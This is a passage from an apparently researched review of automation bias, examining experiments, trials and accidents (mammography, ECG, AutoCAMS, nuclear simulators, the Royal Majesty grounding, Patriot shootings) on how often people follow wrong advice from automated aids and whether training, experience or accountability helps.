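Yet the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. Their average distance from the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results can hold because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still cross to the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the true value is 24 percent, an expert first estimates 10, and the AI estimates 30. If the expert then settles on 27, the error shrinks from 14 points to 3, but the laboratory now accepts a sample it should have rejected. Greater average accuracy therefore does not guarantee better decisions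 when those decisions depend on a threshold, as many console alarms do.

#### Time pressure

Time pressure did not change how often people abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice, which happened in 19 of 280 judgements in each condition. But it did seem to make these reversals more serious, as the final estimates were wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it.

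Both results are uncertain. There were so few reversals that time pressure could have raised or lowered the true rate by about four percentage points without the experiment detecting it. The difference in error size is based on 19 cases in each condition, and errors varied so much within each condition that chance could easily explain the difference. Rosbach and colleagues present these figures as descriptive and did not test them statistically.

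They have better evidence that time pressure made the experts move further towards the AI's estimate. They measured this across nearly all the judgements as

weight of advice = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

where 0 means that the expert ignored the advice and 1 means that the expert adopted it completely. An expert who first says 20 percent, sees the AI say 40 and settles on 30 has a weight of 10/20, or 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a difference that chance would produce less than 2 percent of the time. More experienced experts gave the advice less weight, as did those who had been more confident in their first estimates.

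#### Reasonable averaging and random variation

Averaging two independent estimates that are about equally good is usually more accurate than relying on either one, so a weight of about 0.5 is not obviously a bias. But averaging can also turn a correct judgement into a wrong one. In the example above, if the true value is 22 percent, the expert has moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one by giving the AI's estimate no more weight than their own. Experts can therefore abandon a correct judgement without trusting the system blindly, and some of these reversals result from a policy that improves accuracy overall.

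The study also lacks a group that judged the images twice without AI. Estimates of this kind are known to vary widely, and some would have crossed the 25 percent line after two weeks without any advice. The weight of advice has the same problem, because the formula attributes every change from the first estimate to the AI. The study's regression has a similar weakness, since an expert's second estimate and the AI's estimate both tend to approach the true value and would be related even if the expert had never seen the AI's answer.

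Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7 percent falls within the 6 to 11 percent range from older studies and suggest that automation bias is fairly robust across clinical settings. The agreement supports this less than it appears to, because the rate depends on how often the aid is wrong, how often people are right without it and what counts as correct, and the studies differ in all three. Two studies could report similar percentages even if their participants responded to wrong advice very differently.

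### The 26 percent figure

Another widely quoted figure is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. It comes from the review by Goddard and colleagues, and Rosbach and colleagues still cited it in 2026, by way of a later review. It does not measure reversals, because researchers in the underlying studies compared decisions made with and without wrong advice and did not record participants' first judgements.

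Goddard's thesis gives the counts. Three of the four studies (Hillson et al., 1995; Tsai et al., 2003; Southern et al., 2009) concerned electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. Machines often print these traces with an automatic interpretation. In the fourth study, Sowan et al. (2006) asked nurses to find errors in drug infusions for children.

| Study | Wrong decisions with wrong advice | Wrong decisions in the control condition |
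|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| Total | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

Wrong decisions were 26 percent more common with wrong advice (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). This is a relative increase. In absolute terms, the rate rose by 12 percentage points, from 42 to 54 percent.

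The ratio may not hold for an easier task. In Hillson's study, people without advice were already wrong 70 percent of the time, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.43 even if everyone given wrong advice had made an error. By contrast, the students in Lyell's prescribing experiment rarely rejected a safe drug on their own, and a false alert raised that rate almost ninefold. A 26 percent increase may therefore greatly understate how much a wrong diagnosis raises the error rate of an operator who can normally read the gauges correctly.

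The studies also have weaknesses. Sowan's nurses worked with either computerised or handwritten orders, so that comparison is not really between advice and no advice. Tsai's 360 readings came from only 30 physicians, and treating the readings as independent makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The four studies agree in direction, but they are few and most concern one kind of test.

Wrong advice can still do serious harm. In Southern's study, 17 of 56 doctors who saw a trace with a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who saw the same trace without the reading.

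The pooled studies did not record reversals, but they allow a rough estimate of something similar. People made the right decision 58 percent of the time without advice and 46 percent of the time with wrong advice. If wrong advice never helped anyone, it turned about one in five decisions that would otherwise have been right into errors. This is the closest equivalent to the 50 percent in the invented example, which was the share of correct judgements that people abandoned after wrong advice.

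### Wrong advice from a language model

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of whether doctors accept errors from ChatGPT. The researchers ran the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictional cases and could choose to consult suggestions from the language model GPT-4o. One group received sound suggestions throughout, while the other received suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers. About 70 percent of the doctors in both groups consulted the suggestions.

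Patel reports in a newsletter on healthcare technology that the errors affected three of the six cases. Doctors who received them averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the other doctors. The reported difference of 14 percentage points is larger than the gap between these averages, probably because of a statistical adjustment. Doctors who received the errors were also 18.3 points less likely to put the correct diagnosis first.

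The averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. The gap was presumably larger among doctors who read the suggestions.

Patel attributes the lower scores to exposure to AI, but both groups had access to it. Qazi's trial, like Dratsch's mammography experiment, had no unaided group, so some of the gap may exist because the second group missed out on good advice. In the earlier trial of GPT-4, access to the model made little difference to doctors' scores. If good advice helped as little in Qazi's trial, wrong advice would account for nearly all of the gap. However, the doctors in Qazi's trial had more training in using AI, so they may have gained more from good advice.

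The published comparison is between groups and not between each doctor's first and final answers, so it gives no reversal rate.

### The missing figure for consoles

Nearly all of these data are clinical. None of the gauge or process-control experiments described so far asked participants for their own diagnosis before showing them the aid's, so there is no direct estimate of how often console operators abandon a correct diagnosis after wrong advice.

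The first AutoCAMS experiment comes closest. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the extra fault correctly, compared with 24 of 42 who received a wrong diagnosis from the aid. The calculation used for the pooled clinical studies implies that wrong advice turned about 38 percent of potentially correct diagnoses into errors. For false alerts in Lyell's prescribing experiment, the figure is about 61 percent. Together with the 20 percent from the pooled studies and the 34 percent estimated from Goddard's experiment, these figures suggest that people who are right, or would have been, follow wrong advice much more often than the usual 6 to 11 percent implies. But the figures come from different tasks, and the AutoCAMS estimate depends on a single fault and small groups.

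To measure reversals directly at the cooling circuit, researchers would have to record five things for every fault:

- the operator's diagnosis from the gauges, and how confident the operator was
- the aid's diagnosis
- which gauges the operator looked at after seeing it
- the operator's final diagnosis
- the actual fault

Researchers should choose at random the faults on which the aid is wrong. They should also include one comparison group that diagnoses each fault twice with no advice in between, and another that sees the aid's diagnosis from the start, as operators normally do.

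Operators can also abandon a correct judgement because the aid raises no alert. An operator may notice the tank level falling and suspect a leak, then see that there is no alert and decide that nothing is wrong. Researchers will miss this reversal if they ask for a diagnosis only after an alarm. To detect it, they would have to ask at intervals during normal running whether the operator suspects a fault, then show the aid's status and ask again.

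Such a study would also have to be large. Suppose operators reverse 30 percent of their correct judgements when they meet wrong advice. To estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 80 such judgements. If operators are right 85 percent of the time on their own and the aid is wrong on 5 percent of faults, that takes about 1,900 faults, and more if some operators are much more easily swayed than others. If researchers count only the aid's first failure for each operator, they would need about 95 operators. That is more than took part in either of the main AutoCAMS experiments, even before adding the two comparison groups.

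## Whether training, experience, a second person or accountability reduces the errors

Operators who follow wrong advice have often skipped the readings that contradict it, or opened them without taking them in. A few experiments, most of them small, have tested whether training people to check helps, and some found that it reduced errors. Researchers nevertheless often repeat that training doesn't work. Parasuraman and Manzey put it most firmly in the abstract of their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, where they wrote that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

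### Instructions, prompts and a second person

One experiment in Skitka's NASA report tested several remedies at once, using the gauge task described earlier. It involved 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Each student or pair completed four trials, in which the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In a pair, the "pilot" tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the display while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

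Besides the usual warning that the aid could fail, the experimenters gave three versions of the training. Some crews learned only that they could check the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. The rest also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

| Training (students working alone count as crews) | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
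|---|---|
| Crews could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Crews must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Crews must check the aid, with both errors explained | 2.59 |

Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt significantly changed the number of omission or commission errors. Training did not significantly change omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, but crews who had heard the explanation made fewer commission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) also reported a reduction in commission errors only, in the abstract of their journal article on crews and training. Saying that training cannot prevent automation bias is therefore misleading if it means that training has no effect, although training does not eliminate the problem. Even the crews with the fullest training followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions.

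Skitka concluded that the explanation worked and the order to check did not, but the reported figures do not clearly show a difference between the two. Each training group had only about 32 crews, and scores varied so much that chance could easily produce the gap between 3.31 and 2.59. The reported test statistic is also about three times as large as the means and standard deviations imply. The gap between 3.84 and 2.59 is less likely to be due to chance. The order to check may also have helped a little, because an experiment of this size could miss a moderate benefit.

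It is less surprising that omission errors did not fall. The prompt could not have prevented them, because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction. The explanation might have prevented them, since the experimenters told those crews to watch the gauges even when the aid was silent. But watching the gauges continuously during the tracking task takes more effort than checking an instruction with one glance at a gauge the aid has just named.

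The second person's failure to help is more striking. On average, 31 percent of the unannounced events were missed. If two students each missed that share while watching independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size. The multiplication problems may have taken up the co-pilots' attention, or each student may have left the watching to the other. The result is good evidence that a busy colleague who sees the same alerts adds little protection. The experiment did not test a colleague whose only job is to diagnose faults from the gauges without seeing the aid's answer.

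### Professional crews

A parallel study, *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001), tested professional flight crews in a cockpit simulator, again with training about automation bias and prompts to verify. Neither the training nor the prompts had a detectable effect, and automation bias persisted in the two-person crews. According to Skitka, the study had no pilots flying alone, so it cannot show directly how much a second pilot helps.

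Crews also remembered signs of fire that had not been present, as the single pilots had after the false engine-fire warning in the 1998 study. Having a second crew member evidently did not correct the false memory. A crew's performance when the automation failed depended mostly on the importance of the event and on how well that crew had flown a control leg.

The training may have helped students more than pilots because it told pilots little they didn't know. The pilots who shut down an engine in the 1998 study did so even though they already knew that the warning alone was not enough. Alternatively, the training may have helped crews somewhat without the study detecting it, because crews in a simulator usually face only a few planted failures.

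### Practising with an aid that fails

Trainers can let people see an aid fail instead of telling them that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried this with 24 engineering students in AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation that logs which readings people open. They excluded one student who had not followed the instructions.

The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they learned to use the aid, which raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to check it. The students then practised on ten faults. The aid worked perfectly for half of the students, while for the other half it failed to raise an alarm for two of the faults. The students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter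 told them how they had done, so nobody could overlook the failures.

A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed immediately. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Also met missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

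The difference at the first missed alarm is very large, and chance would rarely produce it, but its exact size is much less certain. The percentages correspond to about 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so the true rate could be from roughly 44 to 97 percent after a warning alone and from 2 to 52 percent after practice with failures.

The gap had almost disappeared by the second missed alarm, because the students who had only been warned had now seen the aid fail too. They seem to have learned as much from that one failure during the test as the others had from two in practice. The training is still useful, because an operator at a plant with a very reliable aid might wait years for the first missed alarm, and it is far better to learn from one in a simulator than from one that leaves a real tank empty.

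Students who had experienced missed alarms also checked the readings more when no alarm was on. In the two minutes before a fault, they opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. But students who noticed the first unannounced fault had not checked significantly more than those who overlooked it. More frequent checking therefore probably explains the benefit, but this has not been proven.

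Practice with missed alarms did not protect students from following false diagnoses. At the end, 74 percent of the students followed the false diagnosis, split about equally between the two groups. Both groups had checked the earlier, correct diagnoses equally thoroughly, opening an average of 60 percent of the necessary readings. Students who rejected the false diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the necessary readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent among those who followed it.

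Students in the later AutoCAMS experiments checked much more thoroughly and followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis less often. Better preparation might explain some of the difference, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

### Training for one failure at a time

The same research group had already tried the opposite training in an experiment with 24 participants, reported in 2006 and 2008. During practice, the aid raised the alarms correctly but sometimes gave a false diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues report that participants who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but did not look at the readings any more often when no alarm was on.

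The two experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the function they have seen fail, not the aid as a whole. An operator at the cooling circuit who has practised with leaks the aid missed may watch the tank level closely but still close the isolating valve when the aid mistakes a blocked filter for a leak. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training should include failures of every function the aid performs. They add that this selectiveness is desirable, because an operator who stopped trusting good diagnoses after one missed alarm would lose much of the aid's benefit.

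Bahner and colleagues also conclude that omission and commission errors are independent, since students who made one were no more likely to make the other. That is hard to establish with 23 people, only 6 of whom avoided the commission error. If they are right, the finding complicates Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which a general reduction in attention produces both errors. People may instead decide separately how closely to watch each function.

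More checking also does not necessarily mean fewer errors. In the experiment that included false diagnoses during practice, Manzey and colleagues reported that 21 percent of participants, about five people, followed the false diagnosis in the test. That is too few to usefully estimate how many errors the training prevented.

Reichenbach and colleagues provide a larger test, though the failure came at the start of the working session and not in training. Students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow another at the end, and nearly all of the benefit appeared among those who met the final error after only five correct diagnoses:

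| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed it | 0 of 22 followed it |
| 20 | 3 of 22 followed it | 2 of 22 followed it |

The protection may have worn off over the longer session, although the students with an early failure were still checking more thoroughly. The numbers are too small to confirm this, because one or two different decisions would change the result.

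No experiment in this group tested people again weeks or months later, so we don't know how often operators would need to repeat the training, or whether it could replace planted test failures during live operation. The best-supported conclusion is that meeting a particular kind of failure makes people check for that kind of failure over the next hour or two.

### More practice and better-divided attention

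Practice that doesn't include failures of the aid has worked less well. Indramani Singh and colleagues found no gain from 60 minutes of manual practice in a multitask flight simulation, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. This makes sense if people miss failures because they are attending to something else. Manual practice makes people better at recognising a drifting pointer, but they still have to look at it, and the practice gives them no reason to expect the aid to fail.

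Variable-priority training addresses attention more directly. Trainees practise several tasks together while the instructor changes which one matters most, so they learn to shift their attention deliberately instead of following a fixed routine. This might make it easier for an operator to keep checking the gauges while completing a shift log. However, researchers have done little to test whether the training reduces omission errors with automated aids, and none of the AutoCAMS training experiments used it.

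### Holding people accountable

People might check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. In a separate experiment with 181 participants, also published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people they held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

The improvement may have come from knowing the goal rather than from being held accountable. People who are told they will have to justify their accuracy also learn that accuracy is the goal. When tracking, map-reading and gauges compete for attention, knowing this could lead someone to check the gauges more often, even if they expected no interview afterwards. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a group that was given the same goal but not held accountable. If stating the goal is enough, a control-room manager could reduce errors by stating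 priorities, without threatening anyone with an inquiry.

In the 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots did not significantly change their performance. Professional pilots already work under strict accountability every day, so an experimenter can add little to it. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

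### Whether experts are less susceptible

Airline pilots in the 1998 study missed many unannounced failures, as students did in Skitka's gauge experiment. The tasks differed too much to rank the two groups, but professional experience did not eliminate the pilots' errors. In the 1998 study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, by contrast, the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions.

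These findings need not conflict, because experience can have two effects. Radiologists get better at judging mammograms without help over years of reading them, while pilots in automated cockpits also spend thousands of hours seeing the automation work, which gives them a good reason to stop checking it. The same distinction would apply to console operators, who may gain or lose skill at diagnosing faults depending on how much of the diagnosis the aid does for them.

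#### Clinicians with specialist training

Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, tested whether skill at the task helps. They asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany to judge from photographs whether the skin around chronic wounds was macerated (softened by moisture). Participants judged six images alone, then six with recommendations from an AI system. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers did not warn participants that the system could make mistakes.

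Participants with certified training in wound care agreed with 29 percent of the wrong recommendations, and those without it agreed with 46 percent. An answer of "not sure" counted as half an agreement. The gap was still 12.5 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for profession, age, gender, opinion of the system and accuracy on the unaided images. Participants who were more accurate on the unaided images also agreed with fewer wrong recommendations, while those who considered the system more useful agreed with more.

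The certificate covered wounds, not automation, so the result suggests that competence at the underlying task offers some protection. But participants were not randomly assigned to the training, and nurses and physicians who seek a certificate may have been more careful from the start. Some participants would also have made the same mistakes without the advice, and their accuracy on six other images is only a rough way to account for this. Each person saw just three wrong recommendations.

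#### Military cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

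In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials and members of the public in 9.0 percent. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for several differences between the groups.

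In practice rounds without time pressure, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their guess to the advice, so many of the public's switches may not have involved giving up real knowledge. The gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy in practice, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

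Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the researchers described it as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

The researchers also report that each group rejected correct advice in roughly 45 percent of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure appears to include people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change. If so, the similar percentages do not show that cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept good advice.

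Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' advantage may come from West Point's teaching about AI, but they accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets also differed from the public in nationality and military training, and they took part in 2025, while the public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The study is stronger evidence that some groups resist wrong advice more than others than that any particular course helps.

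#### Experts doing their own kind of work

Many experiments on AI advice test people who have no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments, and gave them problems such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested people with relevant expertise on tasks unlike their normal work. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did their own kind of task, as they did in all four studies that found none.

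Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that motivation could explain the pattern as well as expertise could. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, while a clinician trying out a clinical tool has a reason to find its faults. Paying people for accuracy may not close the gap alone, since Beck's large experiment found no consistent benefit from it. Counting the studies that did or did not find an effect is also a rough method, because a small study of experts can easily miss a real effect.

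The comparison is a good reason not to apply crowd workers' error rates directly to plant operators. But the film readers and air traffic controllers described earlier, whose tasks were close to their daily work, also missed more when their aids flagged nothing.

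## Evidence from control rooms, deployed systems, accidents and surveys

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, or professionals working alone on a simplified version of their job. In a nuclear control room, by contrast, a licensed crew works together from written procedures and knows the plant well enough to predict how it will respond to many faults. Few experiments have tested such crews, and the best-known one has led to a long dispute over whether the laboratory findings apply to them.

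### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The dispute concerns the "lumberjack" model, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. It predicts that a higher degree of automation helps operators while the automation works but makes them do worse when it fails, because they have lost track of what the system is doing. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and others found this pattern in 2014 when they pooled 18 studies, most done in laboratories.

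Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the model with data from eight licensed crews. In 2002, the crews had worked in a full-scale simulator at Halden, Norway, using software that guides operators through a procedure step by step. One version of the software left the work to the crew, and three others did progressively more of it.

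Each crew worked through four scenarios, one with each version. Each scenario began with a half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief valves. One valve stuck open, so the software could not go on to the next step. The best response was to close the block valve on the same line. A new disturbance followed, such as a steam leak or the loss of a cooling pump, and then an automatic reactor shutdown. Both brought the relief valves into use again, and the crew had to deal with the stuck one while handling everything else.

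Crews with more automation had about the same response times, performance and workload as those with less. They also had better situation awareness, meaning they better understood what was happening in the system and what it implied. The model predicts the opposite, and only the operators' own opinions supported it. They reported more difficulty staying in the loop when the software did more.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation), object that the equipment failed, not the software. A relief valve broke, and the software stopped because it could not complete the step. It never gave a wrong instruction or misreported the state of a valve. Working software that helps crews manage a fault might well improve their response.

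*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) argues against defining automation failure so narrowly. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists "systemic" failures in which the automation runs as programmed but does not recognise a broken component, or hides the fault by compensating for it. In the cooling circuit, for example, a controller that speeds up the pump as the filter clogs would keep the flow normal and conceal the blockage. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that operators care whether the automation still supports them, not which part of it broke.

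The broader definition is sensible for studying plant safety, but the experiment still does not test automation bias, because a commission error requires wrong advice and the crews received none. The results show how well crews dealt with a broken valve while software ran the procedure, but not how often licensed operators would follow a wrong diagnosis.

The finding about situation awareness is also open to question. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers scored how well these ratings matched those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Mica Endsley, who developed a standard measure of situation awareness, argued in 2024 that hindsight distorts ratings made afterwards. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson say that the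 stuck valve caused trouble throughout the scenario, so operators had its importance in mind all along. They also wanted to avoid stopping the simulation to ask questions. These are fair reasons for using the measure, but they don't show that operators who knew the valve's position mattered also knew whether it was open.

Endsley also argued that eight crews were too few, since a comparison of two versions of the software with so small a sample would probably detect only a very large difference. Skraaning and Jamieson answered with a larger analysis that added two scenarios from the same series of experiments. It again found no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70), and they put its statistical power at 94 percent. This is much stronger evidence than the original analysis, but the power figure assumes an effect of a certain size, so the larger analysis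 could still have missed a smaller loss of performance.

Skraaning and Jamieson are right on some points. Endsley treated overlapping confidence intervals as a reason to doubt the differences between conditions, which is a mistake when the same people work under every condition. Endsley also claimed that the crews had no competing tasks, but they had to diagnose several problems at once. A more serious limitation is that a relief valve stuck in all four scenarios, so the fault could surprise each crew only once. Skraaning and Jamieson note that crews still varied widely in whether and when they thought of the block valve. The fault evidently remained difficult, but it was probably no longer unexpected by the second scenario.

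### Other evidence from nuclear operators

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes three further studies. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on how people handled failures. But the reported statistics imply only six participants, and the presentation describes them once as mostly engineers and once as licensed operators. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers flagged 17 occasions on which operators had probably lost track of the plant. After experts reviewed these occasions, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

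In the remaining study, the researchers tried to classify realistic scenarios by degree of automation. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on whether they measured the number of automatic actions, the duration of those actions or the amount of manual work. Researchers can vary the degree of automation in a laboratory while keeping the task the same, but in a working plant the two change together.

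Jamieson and Skraaning also compare their results with four studies of pilots, air traffic controllers and military personnel. They count Metzger and Parasuraman's conflict-probe experiment as showing no effect on performance after a failure. The drop in detection described earlier was not statistically significant, but that does not show the probe did no harm.

Evidence from other nuclear experiments is mixed. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* describes a 1991 experiment at Halden in which a fault-diagnosis program improved operators' own diagnoses. This program is much more like the aid at the cooling circuit than procedure software is, but an average improvement does not show what operators did when the program was wrong. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures lowered workload and maintained good performance but reduced situation awareness, contrary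 to the Halden result.

There is good reason to expect professionals to behave differently from students. Skraaning and Jamieson quote Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies automation, on a weakness of laboratory research, including Loft's own. The aid usually fails a fixed number of times at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails, whereas pilots and military operators learn the circumstances in which it fails. An operator who knows that the aid confuses leaks with blocked filters during start-up can check it then and trust it the rest of the time. But this knowledge does not protect against a kind of failure the operator has never seen, and may even make such a failure more surprising.

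Researchers at Halden are now testing how single operators respond to systemic failures in a simulator of a small modular reactor. A conference programme from IFE, the Norwegian institute that runs the laboratory, lists a second such experiment for May 2025 (IFE, 2024). These scenarios should reveal more about omission errors than the stuck valve did, because their automation can hide a fault or work against the operator's goals.

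### A deployed aid that helped

The Swedish mammography trial described earlier gives some reason to be less pessimistic, because it tested radiologists using an aid with real patients. In the full results, published in January 2026, radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual reading by two radiologists.

These percentages count cancers diagnosed between screening rounds as missed. Combined with detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, they imply that about 1.6 cancers per 1,000 were diagnosed between rounds with AI support and 1.8 without it. With AI support, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might have been diagnosed later, and others might never have caused symptoms. AI support clearly increased detection,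 but the rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent probably overstates how many harmful misses it prevented.

The table below shows how such a gain could hide automation bias. Its totals come from applying the trial's two percentages to 1,000 cancers, but the split between flagged and unflagged cancers is invented.

| Cancers | Number | Found without the aid | Found with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the aid | 850 | 678 | 782 |
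| Not flagged | 150 | 60 | 23 |
| All | 1,000 | 738 | 805 |

In this example, readers find 40 percent of the unflagged cancers on their own but only 15 percent with the aid. With it, they find 37 fewer unflagged cancers and 104 more flagged ones, a net gain of 67. The totals would be the same if readers found unflagged cancers just as often with the aid but gained less from its flags, so the totals alone can't distinguish the two cases.

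The software in the trial also decided which examinations went to one radiologist and which went to two. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from directing attention to the riskiest cases, regardless of how the radiologists responded to the software's advice. The combined effect is what matters to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the system.

### A ship off course

Accident reports show how professionals use automated aids under real conditions, but only in cases where something has gone badly wrong. In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

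The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the cable to the ship's satellite-navigation antenna had come loose soon after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without correcting for wind and current. The receiver gave a few short beeps and displayed "DR" in small type. The autopilot steered by these estimates for about 34 hours without raising an alert.

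A separate radio-navigation receiver showed the ship's true position. The officers relied on the satellite receiver and the map on the autopilot's display, which always agreed with each other because the autopilot took its position from the same satellite receiver. A buoy appeared on the radar roughly where the chief officer expected the entrance to the shipping lane. The officer assumed it was the entrance buoy, but it marked a wreck. The second officer did not see the next buoy but told the captain that they had passed it. Lookouts also reported lights that did not belong on the route.

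Like Skitka's students at the gauges, the officers made an omission error. They did check a second display, but it could not have shown that the first was wrong. Verification works only if the readings an operator checks are independent of the aid. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, but also the system's design, the officers' training and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs.

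Those signs look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. Investigators knew where the ship had ended up, so they could pick out the beeps, the letters and the missing buoy from 34 hours of ordinary events. The officers came across them one at a time, while using a receiver that had long been reliable. The accident shows that experienced crews can make this error, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do, because nobody knows on how many other voyages officers ignored the second receiver and arrived safely, or noticed a fault and corrected it.

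### The Patriot shootings

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing two British airmen and an American pilot. Kahn and colleagues use the Patriot as their example of a commission error.

The British aircraft, a Tornado, was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew thought it was heading for them and fired. According to the British board of inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. The system's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad, and the crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

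The crew had little other evidence that the classification was wrong. Friendly aircraft reply automatically to a coded radio signal, but the Tornado's equipment had probably failed, and the battery did not have the codes for an alternative signal. The shooting is therefore a less clear case of automation bias than it first appears. The crew might have learned more by waiting, but a real missile could have killed them while they waited.

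Kahn and colleagues emphasise the organisation more than the crew. They contrast the Army, which favoured the system's judgement when operating the Patriot, with the Navy, which favoured the human operator's judgement when operating its AEGIS combat system. Crews who follow a system's advice because they were trained to are not showing a personal weakness for automation, and better individual vigilance may do little to help them.

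### Alarms explained away

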